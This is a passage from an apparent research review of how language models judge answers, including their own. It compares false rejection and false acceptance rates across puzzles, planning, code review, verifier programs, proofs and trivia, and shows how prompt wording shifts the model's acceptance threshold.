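The Game of 24 prompt asked GPT-4 to report the value of the expression before its verdict, so the output shows where a false rejection began. Of the 1,000 constructed correct expressions, GPT-4 evaluated 816 correctly and got a number other than 24 for the remaining 184. **Miscalculation** therefore probably caused most of its 209 rejections of these expressions.

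GPT-4 labelled only 791 of the expressions correct. In at least 25 cases, it reported a value of 24 but still rejected the expression. A program that read the reported value and ignored GPT-4's verdict would prevent this mistake, but better arithmetic would not.

Asking GPT-4 to check answers may itself have caused some of its arithmetic errors. When Stechly and colleagues asked only for an expression's value, without mentioning 24 as the goal, GPT-4 calculated 84.4% of the correct expressions accurately, compared with 81.6% when it was checking them. The difference was larger for random expressions, at 60.3% compared with 48.8%.

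In graph colouring, GPT-4 mostly went wrong by inventing facts about the problem. In its critiques of the 100 constructed correct colourings, it cited a nonexistent link in 72 cases and gave a vertex the wrong colour in 29. Typically it found two vertices of the same colour and claimed they were linked. A correct colouring has many same-coloured pairs, since a graph with 14 vertices and three colours must reuse colours.

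In one complete run of the loop, GPT-4 invented both a link and a colour match. Its first critique stated that vertices 0 and 3 were linked, although the problem linked vertex 0 only to 7, 8, 9 and 11. In a later round, it reported that vertices 0 and 11 had the same colour, although it had just given them different ones. The colourings in this run were wrong for other reasons, but the same errors can lead to the rejection of a correct colouring. In rare cases, GPT-4 objected that two linked vertices had different colours, which is what the rule requires.

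The equivalent mistake in planning is to report that a move's precondition is unmet when it is met. To check a plan, the model has to track what each move changes. If it fails to register that an earlier move emptied the hand, it will report that the next move is impossible. Stechly and colleagues found that, in both versions of Blocksworld, GPT-4 often misjudged whether preconditions were met.

Some of these mistakes arise because the model gives its verdict before doing any reasoning. The original graph colouring prompt told GPT-4 to reply with a fixed phrase if the colouring was correct and otherwise to point out the faulty links. Stechly and colleagues repeated the tests with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict.

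| | Correct answers rejected, original prompt | Correct answers rejected, step by step | Loop accuracy, original prompt | Loop accuracy, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 20.7% | 4.3% | 3% | 32% |
| Graph colouring | 95.8% | 60.2% | 2% | 0% |
| Blocksworld | 15.5% | 23.9% | 55% | 53% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 97.1% | 72.8% | 0% | 5% |

Reasoning before giving a verdict nearly eliminated false rejections in Game of 24, where the check is one short calculation. It also cut false acceptances there from 10.4% to 0.2%, which probably explains more of the improvement in the loop than the drop in false rejections does. In graph colouring, GPT-4 still rejected three in five correct answers, and in Blocksworld it rejected more than it had without the reasoning. A longer check can catch more real errors, but it also has more steps at which the model can report an error that isn't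 there.

The graph colouring row is further evidence that the loop had a problem besides its verdicts. With step-by-step checking, the ratio of acceptance rates rose from 0.65 to 3.7, which would have made the check helpful with fresh samples, but the loop still solved none of the 100 problems.

### Correct code judged faulty

Code review is a natural place to look for false rejections because the checker often has only a plain-language description to compare the program with. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave three models task descriptions with correct programs and asked whether each program met the requirement. With the simplest prompt, which asked only for yes or no, the models rejected 20% to 48% of the correct programs, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

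Jin and Chen later extended the experiment to five models and added a faulty version of each program. The table gives the false rejection rates that *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) reports for the yes-or-no prompt. QuixBugs is a small set of algorithms with known bugs.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 35.9% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.7% | 25.0% |
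| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 58.5% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 74.7% | 52.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 60.9% | 40.0% |

In both experiments the correct programs were the benchmarks' reference solutions, so no model was checking its own samples. The planning results suggest that models could reject their own correct code less often, but these experiments didn't test this.

Individual figures in this table warrant some caution. With the yes-or-no prompt, GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of the correct HumanEval programs in 2025 but 26.2% in the extended experiment, while its rates on the other two sets hardly changed. The reference solutions are also imperfect labels. As Jin and Chen acknowledge, a description may allow several behaviours, and a model that rejects the reference program may have interpreted the description in another reasonable way. Vague descriptions might account for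 part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's much higher rate on MBPP.

A check can still be useful for selection even if it rejects many correct answers. With the same prompt, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each accepted only 2.4% of the faulty HumanEval programs, and their acceptance rates for correct programs were about 30 times as high. GPT-4's highest ratio with the original puzzle and planning prompts was 7.6, in Game of 24. The faulty programs contained deliberately inserted bugs, though, and a model may have more trouble detecting its own.

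Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons that the models gave for 4,190 false rejections. These rejections came from longer prompts that asked for an explanation, and sometimes also for a corrected program. Such prompts usually produced more rejections. In 48.2% of cases, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong or that a step was missing, often without giving an example input on which it would fail. In another 14.1%, the model added a requirement that was not in the description. A further 13.2% alleged an error at a boundary, such as "less than" where the program needed "less than or equal to", and in 11.7% the model misread the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Most of the explanations claimed that the program would give wrong results, which could have been tested by running it.

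In code review, models also give verdicts that contradict their explanations, but these contradictions account for few false rejections. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to compare verdicts with explanations and found 61 contradictions in GPT-4o's own reviews. In 93% of them, GPT-4o had rejected a program while treating it as correct in the explanation. By comparison, it rejected 451 correct MBPP programs with the longest prompt alone. In most of Gemini 2.0 Flash's contradictions, it accepted a program while describing faults in it.

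### Checks written as programs

A model can also write a program to check answers. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 19 models, some from 2026, on 222 tasks. For each task, a model saw the instructions and the working environment and wrote a program that had to pass every valid solution and fail every invalid one. Yin and colleagues then ran the program on solutions that the model had not seen. These solutions came with the benchmark, so this too is evidence about how models check other people's answers.

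All 19 models were worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, and its programs accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones. Acceptance of valid solutions ranged from 21.1% to 70.2% across the models. Some valid solutions were not falsely rejected but went unaccepted because the program crashed, ran out of time or was missing. Explicit rejections made up 57% to 100% of each model's unaccepted valid solutions.

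On average, the models' programs accepted 79.2% of valid solutions when they only had to check which functions an agent had called and with what inputs. They accepted 40.2% for changes to a software project and 27.7% for tasks in which the agent changed the state of a simulated environment. Valid solutions to the last two kinds of task can take many forms, and the programs often accepted only the form the model had written them to check for.

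In one task, an agent had to handle a customer's request to close a credit card. GPT-6 Astra wrote a checking program with a list of permitted operations but left out a harmless query that the task allowed. The program rejected all nine valid solutions because they used that query. In another task, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program that failed all seven valid solutions because it required their text to be in a data format that the task did not demand. The model had tested the program only on input that skipped the faulty requirement. A second program by the same model, written with different agent software, passed all seven, and both programs rejected all 20 invalid solutions.

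Such errors can make a program reject every solution to its task, valid or not. Programs that did this produced 88% to 96% of the false rejections in the records that Yin and colleagues analysed. Real checks do, then, sometimes reject every correct answer to a question, a possibility the previous section left open. Because these programs reject every candidate, the system returns its fallback however many it draws. GPT-6 Astra's average rates would therefore make its checks look better than they are. A model that judges each candidate in a new prompt might spread its false rejections more evenly across tasks, since it doesn't have to make the same assumption each time.

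Some programs reject a solution because they have found no support for it, even though they have found no fault in it. For a shopping task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a program that compared each solution with the result of replaying an exchange, but the model had never got that exchange to run. The program accepted none of the nine valid solutions. With different agent software, the same model carried out the exchange first, recorded the result and wrote a program that accepted all nine.

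*CP-Agent* (2026) includes a rare analysis of a system checking its own correct answers. The agent solves programming-contest problems and generates extra tests for its programs, but the expected output in these tests is sometimes wrong. The analysis covers 19 cases in which a correct program failed such faulty tests. In each case, the agent ran twice from the same point, once with the generated tests and once without. It never failed with the tests in a case where it succeeded without them. In one example, a correct solution passed the public tests but failed several generated ones, and the agent kept it after further validation. Nineteen cases are too few to rule out occasional harm, but the example shows how a second source of evidence can keep an agent from discarding a correct answer that fails a faulty test.

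### Correct proofs judged flawed

A proof leaves out steps that its reader can supply, so a checker has to decide whether an omitted step is a gap. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller models on olympiad-level proofs written by language models and graded by human experts. The proofs came from existing collections, so the models were not choosing among their own. In the paper, a "false positive" is a correct proof that the checker rejected.

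The smaller models accepted flawed proofs an average of 13.3 percentage points more often than the larger ones, but the two groups' false rejection rates differed by only 1.1 points. Greater ability seems to have helped the models find real errors without making them much better at recognising sound proofs.

One of the three prompts tested required a strict step-by-step evaluation and made the models more likely to reject correct proofs. It lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, by 27.3 points. If the model still caught at least as many flawed proofs, its acceptance of correct ones must have fallen by about 55 points or more. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model checking one step at a time may miss how the proof as a whole resolves an apparent inconsistency. For instance, a variable might look undefined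 on one line even though an assumption ten lines earlier defines it.

Models often struggle to check research-level proofs because specialists leave some conventions unstated. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tests checkers on 11 valid and 10 invalid proofs, with three runs per checker. GPT-5.4 and a Codex model, used as simple checkers, flagged valid proofs for gaps that did not exist or for unexplained notation. They repeated these objections from run to run, so taking several verdicts would not have removed them. An agent that checked each step separately accepted eight of the 11 valid proofs. It did not accept the other three because they relied on unstated conventions. When the researchers gave it the problem's conditions and a reference solution for one of the three, it accepted that proof.

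There is little evidence on how well models judge their own proofs. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), o3 judged 81% of its own proofs correctly and 92% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well on its own proofs (91%) and on o3's (89%). These figures combine false rejections with false acceptances, so o3's lower score on its own proofs could come from rejecting correct ones, accepting flawed ones, or both. Some of the model-written proofs also broke the formal rules of the exercise but were arguably correct in spirit, and accepting one of those would have counted as an error.

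## Do models more often reject correct answers or accept wrong ones?

In most experiments where models check their own answers, they accept many wrong answers and reject few correct ones. There are exceptions, and for one model, which error is more common depends on the task. The high false rejection rates for puzzles, code and proofs therefore don't seem to reflect a general tendency to assume that answers are wrong.

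### Stronger models accept more of their own mistakes

Lu and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing 37 open-weight models of up to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of questions. The models checked their own answers, answers from other models in the same family (such as larger and smaller versions of Qwen3), and answers from other families. They wrote out their reasoning before giving each verdict.

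Larger models rejected fewer correct answers, but they didn't consistently accept fewer wrong ones. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, and slightly fewer from other families. Self-checking gave the smallest verifier gain (the improvement that unlimited resampling would bring), and better solvers gained no more from it than weaker ones.

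Part of this pattern may come from which solvers each average includes. Verifier gain can't exceed the share of the solver's answers that are wrong, so a model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points by checking itself. When the same model checks other families, the average includes weaker solvers with more room to improve. This limit doesn't apply to the false acceptance rate, but a strong solver's mistakes may be harder for any checker to spot.

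Lu and colleagues suspect that models favour solutions that resemble their own. They found that checkers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose written solutions were similar to the checker's, both within and across model families. But two accurate models will tend to write similar solutions anyway, so the correlation could partly reflect the solver's strength.

Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after reasoning post-training, which is later training that improves step-by-step problem solving, and found that it strengthened the pattern. Afterwards, the models rejected fewer of their own correct answers but accepted more of their own wrong ones, and they gained less from self-checking. They gained more from checking other model families' answers, especially the Qwen3 models.

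Lu and colleagues suggest this is because these models already check their work while solving. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The two older families also gained more from a separate check. If a model has already corrected the mistakes it can recognise, a second check would probably miss the ones that remain.

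This explanation remains a hypothesis. A search for phrases can't show whether a model checked anything or corrected an error as a result. The comparison also covers only four model families, which differ in accuracy and training as well as in how often they use these phrases. Lu and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would stop one model from checking itself while solving and then measure whether it accepted fewer of the resulting wrong answers.

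### Hiding who wrote the answer

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, separated a model's leniency toward its own mistakes from its leniency in general. They tested six small open-weight models that accept images and text on five sets of questions about medical images. Each model first answered a question. It then received the image, the question and its answer in a new prompt, labelled the answer correct or incorrect, and gave a short explanation.

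On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. The false acceptance rate exceeded the false rejection rate in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and question set. The published averages imply that the models rejected about 19% of their correct answers, so they accepted correct answers only about 1.15 times as often as wrong ones. A check with these rates would hardly improve the final choice, even with unlimited resampling.

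Some models were far more lenient than others. HuatuoGPT-Vision accepted 92% of its wrong answers and rejected about 3% of its correct ones, while Phi-4-Multimodal accepted 46% and rejected about 36%. Even Phi-4 accepted many pairs of contradictory answers. Jin and colleagues took 255 cases in which it had accepted one answer but given a different one when asked the question again. It accepted both answers in 187 cases, including 63 of the 68 where one answer was "yes" and the other "no".

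A lenient checker accepts wrong answers whoever wrote them. To test whether models also treat their own wrong answers differently, Jin and colleagues had all six models judge every wrong answer any of them gave, without saying which model wrote it. This gave 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers. They then estimated how much the odds of acceptance changed when a model checked its own answer, controlling for each checker's leniency, how convincing each model's mistakes were, and differences between datasets and questions.

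| Checker | Odds ratio for its own wrong answers | 95% confidence interval | Own wrong answers accepted, if it accepts 50% of comparable ones by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 2.81–3.58 | 76% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 4.68–6.19 | 84% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 2.11–2.67 | 70% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 7.37–9.87 | 90% |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 2.06–2.62 | 70% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 3.63–5.25 | 81% |

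An odds ratio of 1 would mean authorship made no difference. The last column gives an example for each ratio, because how much a given ratio changes the acceptance rate depends on the starting rate.

In a separate test with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the models accepted their own wrong answers an average of 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own correct answers 10.5 points more often than other models' correct answers. A model therefore tends to make fewer false rejections and more false acceptances when it checks its own work.

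It is less certain that models favour their own mistakes more than their own answers in general. The average difference across the six models, 7.1 points, is statistically significant, but no single model's difference is significant after correction for multiple tests. Without Gemma-4, whose difference is 26 points, the average falls to 3.3.

Authorship may matter because a model makes the same mistake again when it checks, though Jin and colleagues don't claim to know the reason. They took 1,503 wrong answers and asked the models that wrote them to answer the questions again without seeing the first attempt. The new answer was correct only 8% of the time, and 76% of the time it repeated the original error or was compatible with it. A model that checks by solving the problem again will therefore often confirm its mistake. It might also recognise its own style, which this experiment doesn't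 rule out.

### Leniency depends on the answer

The same leniency appears in text-only trivia. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The model answered each question, then was shown its answer and asked for a one-letter verdict, with no reasoning. It accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Although three-quarters of its answers were correct, it accepted about 1,200 wrong answers and rejected only about 110 correct ones. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, accepted 95% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones.

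Kumaran and colleagues then tested whether Gemma would accept every answer it was given. For each question in a subset of 1,929, they used GPT-4o to generate three wrong answers: a plausible one, one on the right topic but clearly wrong, and one from an unrelated field.

| Wrong answer shown to Gemma | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Its own | 59% |
| Plausible invention | 31% |
| Clearly wrong, same topic | 11% |
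| Unrelated | 2% |

The three kinds of invented answer shared the same prompt, so the fall from 31% to 2% must come from the answers themselves. Plausibility may have contributed to the drop from 59% to 31%, but so may authorship and the prompt's wording, because Gemma had not written the invented answers and the prompt called them "The candidate's answer" instead of "Your answer".

Kumaran and colleagues report that, by a standard measure of bias, the lean toward "yes" almost vanished for unrelated answers. That measure combines the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, so if fewer wrong answers pass while acceptance of correct answers stays near 100%, it moves toward neutral even if the threshold never changes. The results therefore fit a fixed, lenient threshold, with clearly wrong answers far below it and many of Gemma's own mistakes near or above it.

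Gemma seems to evaluate an answer before reaching the instruction to check it. Kumaran and colleagues recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the line break between the answer and that instruction. A simple classifier trained on these activations predicted Gemma's verdict almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.986 overall and 0.958 on wrong answers alone.

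The activations at the line break also affect the verdict. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer with meaningless averaged input, Gemma lost almost all its ability to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Restoring only these activations brought back about 74% of that ability. Removing them from an otherwise normal run had no effect, because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information.

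The probability that Gemma had assigned to an answer while writing it predicted acceptance much less well, and among wrong answers it did so hardly better than chance. Gemma therefore doesn't seem to accept its mistakes simply because it had given them a high probability.

The balance of errors reversed on another task, MNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). In the neutral cases, Gemma accepted only 54.7% of its correct answers and 33.9% of its wrong ones. Because most of its answers were correct, it made about twice as many false rejections as false acceptances. For the other two labels, it accepted nearly all its answers.

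Rejecting more correct answers didn't necessarily make the check less useful for selection. Gemma accepted correct answers 1.6 times as often as wrong ones in the neutral cases and 1.4 times as often in trivia, so the neutral check would be slightly better with unlimited resampling. The trivia check would be slightly better with only two attempts, because its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers differ by 30 percentage points, compared with 21 for the neutral check.

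### The same verdicts can produce either error

The way a system combines verdicts can also determine which error is more common. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. Each model checked its own answer. If it rejected the answer, it looked for the first mistake and rewrote the solution from there. In this paper, a "positive" is an answer the model flagged as incorrect, so a false positive is a false rejection.

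They compared a single verdict with three ways of combining nine verdicts. The table gives their results. The last column is the acceptance rate for correct answers divided by the rate for wrong ones.

| The model rejects an answer if | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | *t*/*f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its only verdict is "incorrect" | 33.1% | 31.7% | 2.1 |
| Any of nine verdicts is "incorrect" | 69.1% | 5.4% | 5.7 |
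| Most of nine are "incorrect" | 30.1% | 29.8% | 2.3 |
| All nine are "incorrect" | 5.4% | 65.3% | 1.4 |

False rejection is by far the more common error with the "any" rule and the less common one with the "all" rule, even though the models and the question they had to judge are the same. Someone who saw only one of these rows could easily conclude that the models were overcritical or too trusting, depending on the row.

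Under all four rules, when the models rewrote the answers they had rejected, they made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. The rules could still work for selection. The "any" rule would do best with unlimited fresh samples because it has the highest *t*/*f*.

The near tie in the first row is an average over several rounds of correction. False rejection rose sharply in later rounds, while false acceptance fell. Samanta and colleagues conclude that models become worse at recognising correct answers as the rounds continue. Some of the change could arise because correct answers leave the loop as soon as the model accepts them, so later rounds contain a larger share of questions on which the model tends to reject correct answers. A single check of fresh answers would probably produce fewer false rejections and more false acceptances than these averages.

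### Why some experiments find mostly false rejections

The table below puts these results beside some of the earlier ones for planning, graph colouring and code.

| Checker and task | Who wrote the answers | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, trivia | Gemma | 2% | 68% |
| GPT-4, Blocksworld plans | GPT-4 | 4% | 38% |
| Six image models, medical questions | Each checker | about 19% | 71% |
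| Eight models, mathematics, science and common sense | Each checker | 33% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 27B, neutral sentence pairs | Gemma | 45% | 34% |
| GPT-4, Blocksworld plans | Researchers | 22% | 11% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval programs | Benchmark authors, with bugs inserted for the wrong versions | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-4, graph colouring | Mostly researchers | 96% | 7% |

Whether a model wrote the answer itself explains some of the differences. The two Blocksworld rows differ sharply, although the prompt and the type of problem were the same. The two groups of plans may have differed in difficulty, but Jin and colleagues' experiment accounted for difficulty and still found that authorship affected how all six models judged wrong answers. Together, these results are good evidence that a model is more likely to accept an answer it wrote itself.

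However, authorship can't explain the graph colouring result. GPT-4 rejected 113 correct colourings. Researchers had constructed 100 of the correct colourings and GPT-4 had written 18, so it must have rejected at least 13 of its own.

The type of task also matters. Gemma's results show this most clearly, because it judged its own answers with the same one-letter prompt on both tasks but was lenient on trivia and strict on neutral sentence pairs. Five of the image models accepted wrong answers at rates 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general images, though the two groups of questions differ in many ways.

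It is less clear which feature of a task makes false rejections common. In graph colouring, code and proofs, an answer is correct only if it has no faults, so a checker that imagines one fault will reject it. Similarly, "neutral" is the right label for two sentences only if there is no implication or contradiction between them. Checking a trivia answer usually requires recognising only one fact. This difference would explain much of the table, but it is conjecture, and mathematics doesn't fit well, because the judges in Iyengar's MATH-500 experiment were lenient even though competition problems take several steps to solve. One test would be to give a model correct colourings of larger and larger graphs and see whether it rejects more of them.

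Models have more trouble telling correct answers from wrong ones on harder tasks, but difficulty doesn't determine which error becomes more common. Lu and colleagues found that models generally judged answers more accurately on tasks they were better at solving. The medical questions and the neutral sentence pairs were both hard to check, yet the models tended to accept answers to the medical questions, while Gemma tended to reject answers for the sentence pairs. When a checker has little evidence either way, its verdict may depend on a default that varies between tasks.

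Newer models still reject some correct answers, so GPT-4's results may not simply be out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much later model, rejected more than half of the correct MBPP programs, whereas GPT-4 was lenient with its own Blocksworld plans. Lu and colleagues found that larger models reject fewer correct answers, but in Naik and colleagues' study of proofs, the stronger and weaker models had almost the same false rejection rate. None of these experiments measures both errors for a leading model of 2026 choosing among its own answers, so the current balance is unknown.

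Whether a model reasons before its verdict doesn't determine which error is more common either. Without reasoning first, Gemma was lenient on trivia, while GPT-4 rejected nearly every answer in graph colouring. When Stechly and colleagues asked for reasoning first, false rejections fell in three of their four tasks but rose in Blocksworld. The models in Lu and colleagues' experiments all reasoned first, and the stronger ones still accepted more of their own mistakes.

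Models can make either error even when the prompt doesn't hint at the answer. The medical prompt offered "correct" and "incorrect" as equal options, and the models mostly accepted wrong answers. Jin and Chen's simplest prompt asked only for yes or no, and the models rejected many correct programs. Prompt wording may still explain some of the variation between studies, but comparing them can't show how much because they also used different models, tasks and answers.

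## How does the wording of the check change the verdict?

To isolate the effect of wording, an experimenter has to change only the prompt and keep the model, questions and answers the same. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that models often became less accurate after reviewing their own answers. Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues credit Huang's team with the hypothesis that correction prompts can push a model away from its best answer.

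In an example from *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024), a multiple-choice question asks where you can find a snake in tall grass, and the model correctly answers "field". The next prompt, in Huang and colleagues' wording, is to review the answer and find problems. The model replies that snakes also live in forests, but that "field" is still correct. It switches to "tropical forest" only after a third prompt to improve its answer "based on the problems you found". The model keeps "field" when the second prompt instead asks whether the response gives the most appropriate answer.

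### Published prompts and reworded versions

Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues measured how often this happens with Llama-3 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects. The model answered each question, reflected on its answer and gave a final one. The researchers took four reflection prompts from earlier papers and reworded each to remove any mention of faults. The table matches prompts to results in the order the paper lists them. "Correct answers lost" means correct first answers that became wrong.

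| Prompt | Correct answers lost | Final accuracy (64.4% before reflection) |
|---|---|---|
| "What's the problem with the response below?" | 18.9% | 57.8% |
| "Verify that the response below is correct." | 7.6% | 63.5% |
| Asks if the response is wrong and, if so, what is wrong | 40.4% | 47.4% |
| Asks if the response is correct and, if so, what is correct | 29.8% | 53.6% |
| "Please review and critique your previous response." | 23.4% | 55.6% |
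| The same, with "appraise" for "critique" | 21.3% | 57.5% |
| Asks for a careful examination "to identify any errors" | 32.5% | 53.2% |
| The same, without "to identify any errors" | 27.3% | 54.3% |

The reworded prompt did better in all four pairs, but the model still lost more than a fifth of its correct answers with three of the four reworded prompts. Fault-seeking words therefore explain only part of the loss. The model may treat any request to look again as a sign that something is wrong. Some answers may also have changed because the model sampled a new solution, and the experiment had no condition in which the model simply answered the question again.

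Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues found that prompts that lost more correct answers also gave lower final accuracy. Some of that correlation is automatic, because each lost correct answer lowers accuracy. Comparing losses with gains is more informative. The worst prompt lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points through lost correct answers and raised it by 9 through corrected mistakes. The prompt "Verify that the response below is correct" lowered it by 4.9 points and raised it by 4.0.

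### A shift in the threshold

We can't tell from losses alone whether a prompt made the model stricter or a worse judge. Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues also reported what happened to the wrong answers for a second pair of prompts, which were identical except for a few words. The fault-seeking prompt described the model as an agent that can "identify mistakes" and told it to check if the answer was wrong. The confirming prompt described an agent that can "verify the correctness" of answers and told it to verify if the answer was correct.

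On MMLU, the model changed 17.0% of its correct answers to wrong ones with the fault-seeking prompt and 0.3% with the confirming prompt. The paper also reports a wrong-to-wrong rate of 62.7% with the fault-seeking prompt and 96.0% with the confirming one. Although this rate could cover every wrong answer that ended up wrong, it fits the published accuracy only if it covers just those the model kept unchanged. If the other 37.3% of wrong answers under the fault-seeking prompt had all become correct, accuracy would have risen to 66.6%. It fell to 59.9%, so about half of the changed wrong answers must have become different wrong ones. Any change of answer can therefore be treated as a rejection.

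Signal detection theory turns such rates into separate measures of discrimination and threshold. It treats the checker's evidence for each candidate as a number. In the simplest version, this number follows a normal distribution for wrong candidates and another, with the same spread but a higher centre, for correct ones. Discrimination, written *d*′, is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations:

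*d*′ = z(*t*) − z(*f*)

Here *t* and *f* are again the acceptance rates for correct and wrong candidates, and z converts a rate into the matching number of standard deviations (z of 50% is 0 and z of 84% is about 1). The threshold's position is

leniency = (z(*t*) + z(*f*)) / 2

which is how far the threshold lies below the midpoint between the two centres. At a leniency of 0, the false rejection and false acceptance rates are equal. The table applies these formulas to all three question sets in the study. CommonsenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

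| Questions | Prompt | Correct answers changed | Wrong answers kept | *d*′ | Leniency | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Fault-seeking | 17.0% | 62.7% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 64.1%, 59.9% |
| MMLU | Confirming | 0.3% | 96.0% | 1.0 | 2.2 | 64.1%, 65.0% |
| GSM8K | Fault-seeking | 24.6% | 60.3% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 82.5%, 64.3% |
| GSM8K | Confirming | 1.4% | 95.0% | 0.6 | 1.9 | 82.5%, 82.6% |
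| CommonsenseQA | Fault-seeking | 12.7% | 66.8% | 0.7 | 0.8 | 76.1%, 71.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | Confirming | 0.3% | 98.2% | 0.7 | 2.4 | 76.1%, 76.2% |

The wording moved the threshold by about 1.5 standard deviations on every set but hardly changed discrimination. The largest difference in *d*′, on MMLU, depends on very few cases, because the model changed only about two of the 641 correct answers (0.3%) under the confirming prompt. If it had changed five, *d*′ for that prompt would be 0.7, about the same as for the fault-seeking prompt, and its leniency would still be 2.1.

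These values are approximate because the rates come from final answers instead of verdicts and the two distributions may differ in shape or spread. But the difference in leniency is too large to result from these inaccuracies alone.

Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues conclude that asking a model to find its mistakes makes it less accurate. Their experiments support this for rewriting answers, but the fault-seeking prompt appears better for selecting them. With unlimited attempts, a check's value for selection depends on *t*/*f*, the rate at which it accepts correct answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. On MMLU, that ratio is 1.32 with the fault-seeking prompt and 1.04 with the confirming one. The confirming prompt rejects few correct answers mainly because it approves nearly everything, so it would hardly help a system choose.

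### Mixing the two prompts

Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues hoped that combining prompts with opposite biases would cancel the biases out. They tried three versions of this "mixture of prompts". The first samples reflections with both prompts and returns the most common final answer, keeping the original answer if there is a tie. The second uses a single balanced prompt that asks the model to check if the answer is "wrong or correct". The third multiplies the probabilities that the two prompts give each possible next token and chooses the token with the highest product.

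| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reflection | 64.1% | 82.5% | 76.1% |
| Confirming prompt alone | 65.0% | 82.6% | 76.2% |
| Vote over both prompts | 65.1% | 82.3% | 76.5% |
| Balanced prompt | 65.2% | 81.3% | 76.3% |
| Multiplied probabilities | 61.5% | 66.6% | 75.4% |

The largest gain on MMLU was 1.1 points, and the confirming prompt alone achieved most of it. On GSM8K, every mixture was less accurate than using no reflection. Multiplying the probabilities left the model unable to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones on MMLU, where it kept 94.7% of its correct answers and 94.9% of its wrong ones.

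The balanced prompt set a threshold much nearer to the confirming prompt's than to the fault-seeking prompt's. On MMLU, leniency was 1.8 with the balanced prompt, 2.2 with the confirming prompt and 0.6 with the fault-seeking prompt, and the other question sets show the same pattern. A prompt that mentions both possibilities equally can therefore still produce a lenient check.

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues also recommend neutral prompts and a temperature of zero, but the gains are again small. They tested GPT-3.5 on CommonsenseQA, varying whether the model reasoned before its first answer and whether it gave its verdict before or after its reasons. Across the four combinations, accuracy changed by between −0.6 and +0.6 points. It fell only when the model neither reasoned before answering nor gave reasons before its verdict.

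The temperature at which a model gives its verdict can change the measured effect of wording. Suppose that a model gives a one-word verdict without reasoning first, and that a new prompt lowers the probability that it accepts a certain correct answer from 90% to 60%. At temperature 1, its false rejections of that answer rise from 10% to 40%. At temperature 0, the model still accepts the answer every time, because acceptance remains the more probable verdict. If another change of wording lowers the probability from 60% to 40%, the model will always reject the answer at temperature 0. The same change of wording can therefore seem harmless in one study and damaging in another that uses a different temperature.

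### Stricter and more permissive standards

In newer models, too, changing the wording mainly moves the threshold for accepting a claim. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, gave models evidence from clinical trials, scientific tables or charts, along with a claim to accept or reject. The hardest false claims had a prominent part that the evidence supported and a less obvious part that it contradicted. For instance, one false claim about a trial that admitted only Japanese women had the right cancer type and required tumour size but the wrong ethnic criterion, allowing women of any background to enrol.

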